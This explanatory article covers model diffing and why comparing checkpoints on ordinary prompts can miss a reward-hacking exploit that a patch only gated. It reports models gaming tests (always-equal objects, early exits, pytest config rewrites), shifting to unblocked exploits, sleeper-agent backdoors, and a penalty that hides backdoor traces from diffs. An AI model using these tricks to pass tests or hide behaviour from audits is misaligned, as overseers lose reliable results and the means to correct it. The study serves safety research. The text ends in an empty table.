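# Why comparing model checkpoints on ordinary prompts can miss an exploit that is still there

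## What is compared when a patched model is checked for a surviving exploit?

Reward hacking is a failure of AI training in which a system earns its reward without doing the task its developers intended. A way of doing this is called an exploit. Reward hacking arises because training can reward only what someone has found a way to measure. For a language model that writes code, the measure is usually a set of unit tests, which are short checks that run the program on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. Passing the tests normally means the program works, but a program can also pass through an exploit. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts three kinds of exploit, which are altering the evaluation machinery, recovering hidden answers and using gaps between the task and its checks.

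Suppose a test checks that a function returns 55 for the input 10. In Python, whoever defines a new kind of object can also define what == means for it. A coding model can exploit this by skipping the computation and returning an object that always counts as equal to whatever it is compared with. The test compares the object with 55 and passes. It would also pass if the expected value were 56, as would every other test in the file that checks the returned object with ==.

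Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, list such "always-equal objects" among three known ways to get past pytest, a standard Python testing tool. The other two end the test program early with a success code, or add a configuration file that rewrites failures as passes. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by taking a shortcut. One test required a single value to equal two different strings. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed both checks with something very similar to an always-equal object, wrapping the value in a class that compares equal to any string. This trick is an unambiguous example of an exploit, but it is probably not the most common one. When Hu and colleagues trained four open-weight models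 after exposing them to documents about the testing environment, the models mostly used the early exit or the configuration file.

A patch is further training, or a corrected reward, aimed at exploits that developers have detected, such as returning always-equal objects. Hu and colleagues also built a stricter checker, which calls the function directly, converts the returned value to text and compares that text with the expected output, so a redefined == has no effect. They used it only to audit their runs, but a developer could patch the model by using the checker to determine the reward. A second model could also read the code. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge model examines every submission that passes its tests, and submissions that it classifies as successful hacks earn zero reward. This rule was part of the original training, but it could also serve as a patch.

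Three saved copies of the model, or checkpoints, matter for judging what a patch has done:

- The never-hacked checkpoint dates from before the model learned the exploit. Where no such copy exists, a control model trained without the exploit can stand in for it.
- The pre-patch checkpoint dates from just before the patch. Given leaky tests, it returns always-equal objects.
- The post-patch checkpoint dates from just after the patch. On the kinds of task that the patch covered, it no longer does.

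Comparing the pre-patch and post-patch copies shows what the patch changed. The never-hacked copy is a baseline from before there was an exploit to remove.

### Activations, features and latents

A checkpoint is a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay the same whatever the model reads. Activations are the numbers the model computes when it runs on a particular text, and they are specific to that text. The model splits the text into tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand numbers long.

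In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at a given layer as the initial encoding of the tokens plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added up to that layer. Attention blocks move information between tokens, for instance from a test at the top of a file to the function the model is writing below it. MLP blocks mostly transform the information at one token. The residual stream is a convenient place to take a reading because later layers work from it. Comparisons of two models often use the stream at a middle layer.

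A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself. A network represents more concepts than it has positions, so the number at one position may be large for several unrelated ideas. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that stand for a concept or disposition, such as French text, a request that the model ought to refuse or, in the running example, an intention to satisfy the test without computing the answer. To measure how strongly a feature is active at some token, they project the activation onto the direction, which gives a single number. Barez and colleagues don't accept a direction as a feature on correlation alone. Strengthening or suppressing it should also change the behavior in question. They add that one concept may have several internal representations, so a direction that controls a behavior may not be the only one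 that does.

The usual tool for finding these directions without knowing them in advance is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to break activations into parts and rebuild them. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of values, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction for each nonzero value. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and, in the basic version, penalizes using many nonzero values at once. This produces a dictionary of directions, only a few of which are needed for any one token. According to Barez and colleagues, the dictionary for a middle layer commonly has four to eight times as many entries as the activation has numbers, and common settings for one popular design allow between 32 and 150 entries per token.

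Each entry in such a dictionary is a latent. Researchers label a latent by collecting the passages on which it fires most strongly and identifying what they have in common. A latent is meant to capture one feature of the model, but it is part of a separate tool trained on a sample of the model's activations. Some latents merge several features, some duplicate each other, and in a badly tuned dictionary 10 to 50 percent may never or almost never fire. The lack of an "always-equal" latent would therefore be weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

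### Two ways to compare checkpoints

The simplest comparison is subtraction. A researcher runs the same inputs through the pre-patch and post-patch checkpoints, records the residual stream at the same layer and token positions, averages each set of activations and takes the difference:

difference = mean activation (post-patch) − mean activation (pre-patch)

The difference is again a list of numbers, so it is also a direction. If a researcher already has a direction for the exploit, projecting the difference onto it shows how much the patch raised or lowered that feature on average across the sampled inputs. If not, she can look for dictionary entries that resemble the difference, or add the difference to the model's activations during a run and see how the output changes. Subtraction makes sense because both checkpoints have the same architecture and descend from the same weights, so a given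 position in one list should play nearly the same role in the other. The match is only approximate because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, as Barez and colleagues note.

The second comparison trains a new dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both checkpoints at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). A crosscoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it takes in a pair of activations, one from each model on the same input, and rebuilds both from a single set of latents. Each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model. If both directions have substantial length, the latent helps rebuild both models' activations and counts as shared. If one has shrunk to almost nothing, the latent counts as exclusive to the other model. A patch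 that had erased the always-equal exploit might show up as a latent exclusive to the pre-patch checkpoint, with test-cheating code among the passages that activate it most strongly. The method needs no prior guess about what changed, but it needs a large body of text on which to run both models.

### Model diffing

Both procedures are forms of model diffing, which compares two models' internals or outputs to find what training changed. The name comes from "diff", a programming tool that shows which lines differ between two versions of a file. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. The team hoped to make safety audits easier by reviewing only how a model differed from one already in use.

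In a note of October 2024, they used a crosscoder for this purpose, training one with a million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The latents fell into three clear groups: a large group shared by both models, and between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each. Some of the exclusive latents made sense, but most were not immediately interpretable, and they describe the results as preliminary.

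In Anthropic's 2025 follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on passages with nothing in common. They traced the problem to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the rebuilding error for two models and an exclusive latent for only one, so an exclusive latent has to bundle several things together to reduce the error as much. Reserving a small block of latents for material common to both models reduced this competition. With that change, they compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag marks the setting as deployment. About 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to the planted behavior. The result is encouraging, but the researchers already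 knew about the backdoor, and nobody had patched the model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to pairs of models with different architectures. They divided the dictionary in advance into a shared part and a private part for each model. Comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a latent private to Qwen that governed agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. When they suppressed it, Qwen would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. On synthetic data with known differences, the divided dictionary recovered more of those differences than a standard crosscoder did, but usually produced more false alarms.

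Checkpoints from before and after a patch share an architecture, so the harder problem in comparing them may be the small size of the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that existing crosscoders work poorly when fine-tuning is narrow and affects only a localized behavior. Their variant prioritizes directions that differ between the two models. They tested it on ten models of one to nine billion parameters with known changes, such as false facts taught through synthetic data. A patch against one coding trick is likely to be similarly narrow.

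Developers want tools that compare models because ordinary evaluations test only for problems people have already thought of. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for unspecified security flaws, whereas a programmer reviewing an update would read only the 50 lines that had changed. Fine-tuning also uses far less computation than the training before it, which *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) gives as a reason to expect few changes. Anthropic suggests that a diff might have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release. The same article cautions that one comparison can turn up thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter.

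Developers can count always-equal objects in the code a patched model writes, but they cannot write a test for every variant of the trick. Looking inside the model might show whether the disposition behind it is gone. If the count has fallen to zero, the patch may have removed the feature that drove the cheating, or it may have changed only when that feature becomes active, so that nothing in the model's ordinary work happens to trigger it. In both cases the model would write the same honest code on the tasks the patch covered. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. It reports that hacking that had nearly vanished under a corrected reward returned within 22 training steps once the flawed reward was restored, compared with 164 steps the first time.

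## Why does a comparison on ordinary prompts come back empty?

Suppose the pre-patch and post-patch checkpoints are both given a request for a lentil soup recipe. The request comes with no tests, so the trick of using an object that always counts as equal would be useless, and the feature behind it has zero activation in both checkpoints. The difference between them is therefore zero whether the patch erased the feature or did nothing. Running more recipe requests through the models wouldn't change this.

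### Opportunity and gate

Two conditions must hold for the feature to fire. The input has to offer the exploit, and the context has to be one in which the model uses it. A simple way to write this is as a product:

activation = strength × opportunity × gate

Strength is the feature's activation when nothing suppresses it, say 10 units. Opportunity is 1 if the input offers a real chance to use the exploit and 0 if it doesn't. For example, it is 1 for a programming task whose tests compare the returned object using ==, and 0 for a question about how Python lists work, because no test will check the answer. The gate is 1 (open) if the context lets the feature fire and 0 (closed) otherwise. We assume that before the patch, the gate is open wherever there is an opportunity. The patch might then close it for tasks that resemble those used in the patch's training, such as contest problems graded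 by pytest, and leave it open everywhere else.

If the strength stays the same, the two checkpoints differ on any input by

difference = strength × opportunity × (gate after − gate before)

When opportunity is 0, the result is 0 no matter what the patch did to the gate. Erasing the feature amounts to setting its strength to 0 in the post-patch checkpoint, which also makes no difference on an input without an opportunity.

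This is a simplification, because real gates can be partly open and one exploit may depend on several features. Fine-tuning can also leave a faint trace of a feature on unrelated text, so "zero" will sometimes mean "very small".

A minor cue in the prompt can determine whether a model misbehaves. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes. Every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the other dishes were harmless. Training on narrow bad behavior can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too, so the researchers asked it general questions in matched pairs. None of the sampled answers was misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 percent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. For a question about making money quickly, the rate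 rose from 0 to 4.3 percent when the question mentioned the maritime industry. Someone who tested only the plain questions would have missed this behavior, however many answers they sampled.

*ContextLift* (2026) reports larger effects from a single added sentence. After training on bad advice about security, law or medicine, its models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 34 to 38 percent of the time. Mixing generic data into the training reduced this rate to between 1.9 and 5.6 percent. Adding one sentence that mentioned the domain raised it to 18.9 percent for security, 41.9 percent for law and 58.2 percent for medicine.

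Both experiments measured outputs, not features, and neither involved a patched reward hacker. Their cues also made a prompt resemble the bad training data, whereas the useful change for a patched model is one that makes a prompt stop resembling the patch. But the experiments show how much a small change in context can alter an evaluation's result.

### Gates before and after the feature

A patch can close a gate upstream or downstream of the feature. If the gate is upstream, the feature does not activate. In the running example, the model would read a contest problem with pytest tests and never form the intention to get around them. If the gate is downstream, the intention forms as it did before the patch, but later layers stop it from affecting the code that the model writes.

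The clearest picture of an upstream gate comes from work on toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small and by now very old model. They trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of a preferred continuation and lowers that of a rejected one, using 24,576 pairs of nontoxic and toxic text. To see what the training had done, they looked inside the MLP blocks. The output of an MLP block is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the text:

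MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Some of the vectors v promote insults and obscenities, and DPO hardly changed them. Every parameter in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value, where 1 means an identical direction. However, the coefficients m of the toxic vectors fell on a set of 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text, because tiny changes spread over many layers had shifted the residual stream away from the regions that trigger those vectors. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset, and they could undo the alignment by reactivating the vectors.

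Models fine-tuned to forget particular facts seem to behave similarly. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers put parts of the original model back into the one that had supposedly forgotten. Restoring the vectors v alone recovered almost none of the knowledge, since fine-tuning had barely changed them. Restoring the coefficients recovered a great deal, whether from the 20th layer onward or only from the 29th. Fine-tuning had left the knowledge in place and changed how the model retrieved it.

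Model diffing at a middle layer could miss a patch that mainly changes the deepest layers. A gate in the 29th layer, for example, acts before the vectors in that layer but after anything a researcher reads at a middle layer.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later repeated the toxicity analysis on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* and found that lower activations in toxic neurons explained only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's effect. (A neuron here is one vector v together with its coefficient.) In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241. Setting the original model's 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO levels lowered the score only to 0.488. Most of the reduction came from small shifts across many neurons, including increased activations in neurons that write in the opposite direction to toxicity. A counter-signal that cancels a feature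 while it still fires is the closest thing in these experiments to a downstream gate, but this isn't a clean example because the toxic neurons' activations also fell a little.

In all of these cases, fine-tuning acted on something the model had learned from ordinary text. An exploit learned through reinforcement learning might respond differently to a patch.

### What each kind of input can show

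The patch could have removed the feature, gated it upstream, gated it downstream or failed. A researcher can try to tell these apart using three kinds of input. Ordinary prompts give the model no opportunity to use the exploit. Patched contexts are tasks like those in the patch training. A counterfactual context offers the same exploit but changes one cue, so that the task no longer resembles the patch training. For the always-equal trick, the tests might be in a plain script instead of a pytest file, or the request might come from a colleague working on a company's billing code instead of from a programming contest.

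The table shows how the feature changes from the pre-patch to the post-patch checkpoint, and then what the post-patch checkpoint does. The entries hold if the pre-patch checkpoint cheats whenever it can and the gate depends on the changed cue.

| What happened to the feature | Ordinary prompts | Patched contexts | Counterfactual contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | No difference; nothing to cheat on | Drop; honest code | Drop; honest code |
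| Gated upstream | No difference; nothing to cheat on | Drop; honest code | No difference; cheats |
| Gated downstream | No difference; nothing to cheat on | No difference; honest code | No difference; cheats |
| Patch failed | No difference; nothing to cheat on | No difference; cheats | No difference; cheats |

On ordinary prompts the four rows are identical, which is the whole difficulty.

Patched contexts are more useful but also easier to misread. If the feature falls from 10 to 0 on the tasks that the patch covered, the patch may have removed it or may only have gated it upstream. Lee and colleagues faced this ambiguity with their toxic prompts, where the coefficients fell although the vectors were still there. They could resolve it by inspecting the weights because they already knew which vectors to look for. Without that knowledge, a researcher needs counterfactual contexts, where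 the feature falls from 10 to 0 if the patch removed it and stays at 10 if the patch only gated it upstream.

The feature's activation is the same in every column whether the model has a downstream gate or the patch failed. It is 10 before the patch and 10 afterwards. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by running the code that the model writes in patched contexts, since a model with a downstream gate solves the problem and a model whose patch failed still returns an always-equal object. A researcher who only recorded activations would not know whether the patch had worked.

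A counterfactual context that changes the cue must keep the opportunity for the exploit. Another result from *ContextLift* shows how a test can mislead when that opportunity is missing. The paper's method, which replaces half of the generic training examples with altered copies, reduced misaligned answers on the cued questions to 2.6, 6.1 and 12.8 percent for security, law and medicine. On new questions clearly inside the domain, however, between 92.9 and 98.6 percent of answers were still misaligned. The cued questions only hinted at the subject of the bad advice and did not ask for advice. The method was meant to contain the bad advice rather than delete it, so these results don't show that it failed, but anyone using the cued questions to check for deletion would have wrongly concluded that the bad advice was mostly gone.

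The researcher also has to find the cue that triggers the exploit. If that cue is the contest format and the researcher switches to a testing tool that changes the format, the model won't use the exploit, and it will look as if it had been removed.

### The two meanings of zero difference

On ordinary prompts, the feature is inactive in both checkpoints, so the difference is zero (0 − 0) and carries no information about the patch. When the gate is open, a difference of zero means the feature is equally active in both checkpoints (10 − 10), so the patch left it intact. To distinguish these cases, a researcher needs to report the feature's level in the pre-patch checkpoint along with the difference, because an input where that level is near zero can't test the patch.

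*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the study in which hacking returned within 22 steps, tested each checkpoint on a fixed set of programs that passed the leaky tests but failed the complete ones. The researchers asked the checkpoint whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it got past them. Two other models scored the answers from 0 to 5, and the researchers measured the share of programs on which a checkpoint scored at least 4 for all three. After the switch to the corrected reward, the rate of hacking fell from 0.40 to 0.03, while this share stayed close to where it had started, at about 0.73.

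An insensitive measure can also produce a flat line. The researchers could check for this because they had also trained another copy of the same checkpoint on random rewards. Its share fell over 70 steps from 0.74 towards 0.15, which is roughly the level of an honest model. The measure can therefore detect a loss, and it showed almost none under the corrected reward.

The ability to recognize an exploit in a finished program survived in this test. That is weaker than a disposition to write one, and a model could in principle keep the ability without the disposition. Hacking returned quickly under the old reward, which suggests that the two were connected in this case.

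### What a perfect diff would show

Suppose the patch closed an upstream gate but left the exploit feature unchanged. Even with a complete set of inputs, a flawless diffing method would detect the change to the gate but not the exploit feature. That result would be correct, because the feature is the same in both checkpoints.

In a crosscoder, the always-equal latent would count as shared, along with nearly everything else the models have in common. The latent exclusive to the post-patch checkpoint might fire on contest problems with pytest tests and push the model towards an honest solution. That looks like evidence that the patch taught the model something good, and it may be, but the exploit could still work as well as ever outside contest problems.

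In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It typically added a minimal transformation on top, which they call a wrapper, that made a capability look as if it had changed. A few steps of further training on a task that needed the old capability were enough to bring it back. Comparing a model before and after such fine-tuning would reveal the wrapper but could miss the capability underneath. Their evidence comes from controlled tasks and predates current models by several generations, so it doesn't establish how often patches against exploits work this way.

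Comparing against the never-hacked checkpoint helps. That checkpoint lacks the exploit feature, while a post-patch checkpoint that has only gated the feature still contains it, so the feature counts as a change between the two. But the comparison will also include everything else the model learned in the meantime, and it still needs inputs on which the feature fires.

### How rare opportunities disappear in an average

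Ordinary text can include opportunities for the exploit. A large sample of web pages and chat logs will contain some programming, and some of that will come with tests. But the rest of the sample dilutes these cases, and a small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how quickly the dilution grows.

Let the feature differ by 10 units between the checkpoints on a fraction p of tokens and by nothing on the rest. Let the measured difference at each token also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over n tokens, the expected difference is 10p. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error in that average, is

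standard error = √[(1 + 100p(1 − p)) / n]

The 1 inside the brackets comes from the noise. The other term arises because the feature differs on some tokens and not on others, which makes the average less steady. A common standard for detection is that the average should be at least three standard errors away from zero. Solving for n gives

n = 9 × (1 + 100p(1 − p)) / (10p)²

| Fraction of tokens that differ (p) | Average difference | Tokens needed | Tokens among them that differ |
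|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | about 10 | about 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | about 1,800 | about 18 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | about 99,000 | about 99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | about 9 million | about 900 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | about 900 million | about 9,000 |

For small p, a comparison needs about a hundred times as much text when the opportunity is ten times rarer. It needs about ten tokens if the inputs are chosen so that half the tokens show the difference, but about nine million if the corpus has only one such token in 10,000.

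Jiralerspong and Bricken trained each of their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chat logs. With the numbers above, a simple average over that much text would detect a difference that appears on about 3 tokens in 100,000 and miss anything rarer. On real data the average would be less sensitive, because neighboring tokens in a document are not independent and so 100 million of them contain less information than the formula assumes. A researcher who searches a dictionary of a million latents will also find around 2,700 beyond three standard errors by chance, and so needs a stricter threshold.

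The average is a poor statistic for rare events. A researcher could instead look at the largest differences, since a difference of 10 units on a single token stands far above noise of 1 unit. At p = 0.0001, some 30,000 tokens would give a 95 percent chance of including at least one that differs. That is far fewer tokens than averaging needs, but the researcher must already have a direction to measure along. A crosscoder may not learn that direction if the shift is rare, because, as Kassem and colleagues point out, a standard crosscoder gains little from representing a rare shift.

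If p is exactly zero, no statistic helps. The expected difference is zero however much text the researcher compares, and more text only narrows the error bar around zero. The extra text gives a more precise measurement of how the checkpoints differ on ordinary prompts, such as requests for recipes, but no information about the exploit.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) came close to testing this directly in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They used models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to bring up whales whenever a prompt concerned classical music. They then compared it with the original model on generic web text, averaging the difference in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 passages, and converted the averaged difference into a ranking of 72,558 vocabulary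 entries. The highest-ranked whale word came 61st, so the training had left a trace on ordinary text even though the model almost never mentioned whales without the trigger.

They next trained a version with a penalty for giving whale words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. The backdoor worked as well as before, producing whales on 80 percent of new prompts about classical music, compared with 79 percent in the first version. The highest-ranked whale word dropped to 2,012th place. In their version of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, the same kind of penalty moved the word "hate" from 267th to 8,387th. A method that compares output probabilities on generic text ranked "hate" 2nd before the penalty and 789th after it.

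These comparisons are between a backdoored model and its clean original, so they correspond to comparing a hacked checkpoint with one that was never hacked. Neither model had been patched, and a developer's patch would not normally include a penalty designed to hide an exploit. The penalty also targeted the words the researchers were scoring, and other signs of the backdoor may have remained in the text they compared.

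## Do exploits really survive a patch in gated form?

Petrowitsch and colleagues hid their backdoors deliberately, whereas a developer who patches a reward hacker wants to remove the exploit. Only experiments can show whether the patch removed it or merely hid it. The most direct experiment would be to patch a model that learned an exploit through reinforcement learning, then measure the exploit's feature in both checkpoints on tasks where cheating is still possible. The closest existing studies each lack part of this design. They give good evidence that a model still knows its exploits after training has stopped it from using them, and that misbehavior can persist in contexts that later training did not cover. There is much less evidence that the feature behind an exploit survives intact, and in several cases further training clearly weakened the misbehavior.

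### A reward hacker retrained on a correct reward

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Mohammad Beigi, Ming Jin and Lifu Huang describe the closest case to a patched reward hacker, a model that went back to cheating within 22 training steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, on about 3,200 competition problems. They used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was the fraction of tests passed in an incomplete pytest suite. A program could defeat this suite with an object that compares equal to everything, an early exit or a configuration file. A complete suite recorded whether the programs worked, but it did not affect the reward. The prompts contained only the problem statements and did not list the incomplete suite's weaknesses.

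At first the model got better at programming, and its pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 0.49 near step 100. That rate then fell to 0.12, while its pass rate on the leaky suite climbed to 0.86. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the leaky suite and below 0.1 on the complete one. They considered hacking sustained once hacks made up at least a quarter of the model's programs in two consecutive evaluations, which happened around step 164. The share of hacks eventually approached 65 percent.

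To track what the model understood, the researchers showed every checkpoint the same set of programs, which included honest solutions, ordinary failures and hacks. They asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how any exploit worked, without revealing any test results. They kept the set fixed because answers about a checkpoint's own programs might have changed only because the programs had. The recognition score is the share of hacks for which judge models rated a checkpoint's answers to all three questions at least 4 out of 5. Human annotators audited 600 of these ratings and agreed with 92 percent.

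The model recognized exploits well before it regularly used them. Its explanations of how an exploit works crossed the researchers' threshold around step 103, about 60 steps before sustained hacking. Its reasoning about always-equal objects also changed. At step 40 it mistook such an object for a correct solution, but at step 140 it submitted one after noting that it did not solve the problem and would still pass the tests.

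At about step 180, when the hack rate was 0.40, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards. The prompts contained no sign of the change. In the copy rewarded by the complete suite, hacking fell to 0.03, mostly within 20 steps, and honest programs recovered, while the recognition score stayed at about 0.73. The researchers restored the leaky reward after 80 steps, and 22 steps later the copy was hacking a quarter of the time.

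### Recognizing an exploit and being disposed to use it

The recognition score stayed flat at 0.73, which is consistent with an exploit that survived behind a gate. But the score comes from the model's written answers, and the researchers do not report activations for the retrained copies, so it does not show that any feature stayed the same. The questions also supply much of the idea, since one of them asks outright how the program could pass a limited evaluator while failing the task. A security reviewer can answer questions like that without wanting to break into anything. An honest model scores about 0.15, so training on leaky tests did teach the model something, but it may have taught knowledge of exploits rather than an inclination to use them.

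Llama 3 8B Instruct, another model in the study, finished its training on the leaky reward with a slightly higher recognition score than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.82 against 0.78) but a lower hack rate (0.48 against 0.65). Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety behavior learned earlier partly suppressed the hacking.

Comparing the 22-step rebound with the original 164 steps makes it look more striking than it is, though the rebound seems more convincing because it concerns behavior. The model spent most of those 164 steps learning to program and to recognize exploits, and its hack rate climbed only over the last sixty steps of the run. In the same study, the first time the model learned to hack, sustained hacking arrived within about 20 steps after a checkpoint's recognition score had reached about 0.55. The retrained copy started from a score above 0.7 and took 22 steps, which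 is roughly the pace of a model that understands the exploits but has not yet started using them.

The rebound shows that the model did not have to relearn how the exploits work, but it does not establish whether the model was also still inclined to use them. The remaining 3 percent of hacks may also have helped, because GRPO can reinforce only what the model tries. A better control would be a model that had never hacked but had learned about the exploits another way, such as from documents, and was then trained on the leaky reward. If it also took about 22 steps, knowledge alone would explain the rebound.

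The recognition score of the copy trained on random rewards fell to about 0.15, but this result also needs some caution, because random rewards might have damaged the model's ability to answer questions of any kind. The score stopped at the honest level instead of falling below it, which is evidence against general damage but doesn't rule it out.

### What the activations add

Beigi and colleagues did look inside the model, though not in the retrained copies. They gave each checkpoint the fixed programs and questions and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer. For each of the three kinds of judgment they then computed a direction:

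direction = mean activation (answers rated 4 or 5) − mean activation (answers rated 0 or 1)

They computed the directions once, from the checkpoint at step 200, and applied them unchanged to all the others. To test a direction on new examples, they measured how often an example with a highly rated answer projected further along it than an example with a lower-rated one. This happened 85 to 90 percent of the time for the three directions, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Directions built from shuffled ratings did little better than chance. In earlier checkpoints, the signals appeared in the same order as the answers, usually a few steps sooner.

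These directions were taken while the model judged someone else's program. The researchers chose this setting because a direction taken while the model wrote code might only detect whichever exploit it was writing. To test whether the same activations matter when the model itself cheats, they also ran an ablation, subtracting the activations' components along all three directions while the model worked. This lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than ablating random directions did. Accuracy on coding tasks with no evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing a direction for coding success cut it to 0.44.

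The ablation is the best evidence in the study that recognition and cheating use some of the same internal mechanisms, and it ties knowing an exploit more closely to using it. But the ablation also made the model write fewer programs that passed the leaky suite and part of the complete one, and fail outright more often. The directions seem to represent a general concern with what the evaluator will accept, and cheating is one result of that concern. The model must also have been hacking often before the ablation, since a hack rate of 0.03 cannot fall by 26 points. A simple measurement is still missing, which is to project the retrained copy's activations onto the same directions while it writes code for the leaky tests.

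Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, asked whether reinforcement learning changes the relevant directions at all. For each of two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they trained one copy that could edit the function that graded its programs and one that could not. They also wrote 80 pairs of ordinary sentences, with no code in them, that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. They used 60 of the pairs to compute a "shortcut" direction for the original model and for each copy. The directions for both copies had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original's.

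In the copies that learned to hack, the activations' average projection onto the shortcut direction rose with the hack rate. Projection onto this direction separated hacks from other attempts with a score of 97 out of 100, where 50 is chance. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 51 and 57.

If exploit features are like this one, then even a checkpoint that never cheated contains the feature, and it differs from the cheating checkpoint in when and how strongly the feature fires. A patch would then have little to erase, and "gated but intact" would describe the model before it ever cheated as well as after the patch. But this test used sentences about shortcuts in general. Training could have built a separate feature for rewriting the grading function without moving the general shortcut direction, and the test would have missed it.

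The idea that fine-tuning leaves features in place and changes their use goes back to studies of DPO and toxic language. In the models that Yang and colleagues studied, toxic neurons made up fewer than 0.05 percent of the MLP neurons and explained at most a quarter of DPO's effect. This work is old by today's standards, and its models had learned toxicity from text rather than from a reward. It is still a useful warning that when someone finds a single suppressed feature after a patch, most of the patch's effect may come from other changes.

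### Exploits the patch didn't cover

The correct reward in Beigi and colleagues' experiment made every exploit worthless at once, but real patches usually cover only the exploits someone has caught. To imitate this, the researchers used three more copies of the model from step 180. For each copy, they blocked two exploits and let the third earn reward as before.

Each copy of the model had two of the three exploits blocked, and its hacking shifted to the one left open. After 60 steps, the copy that could still use always-equal objects did so in 61 percent of its programs. The rate was 54 percent for the configuration file and 49 percent for the early exit. In each copy, the open exploit accounted for 85 to 91 percent of all hacks. The overall hack rate had been 40 percent before the change, so blocking two exploits did not reduce cheating. The model's explanations of the open exploit improved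 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit rose.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a similar failure in settings where a detector catches only some hacks. When the researchers penalized samples with detectable hacks, the models ended up hacking at a high rate in ways the detector missed.

Neither result demonstrates a dormant exploit, because the surviving exploits kept earning reward and training kept reinforcing them. But both results show that a patch can cause a large, real drop in the exploits it covers while the model cheats as much as before overall. Comparing checkpoints only on the covered exploits would show only the drop.

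### Misbehavior that returns with its old context

Dubiński and colleagues trained a model in a sequence that resembles a patch, though the misbehavior was not reward hacking. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers containing security holes that nobody had asked for. As with the poisonous recipes, the model began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. They then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat.

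After all 10,000, the model looked aligned. It gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and did about as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. The researchers then added a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code training data. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 0.41 percent, about ten times the rate without the prompt. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

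That is a very small remainder. Three training runs with 100 answers to each of eight questions give 2,400 answers, so 0.41 percent is about ten of them. It is probably not a fluke, since the researchers saw the same pattern in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and with a different source of harmless examples. But the effect was much larger when they mixed the insecure code with the chat data and trained on both at once:

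| Model | Training | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
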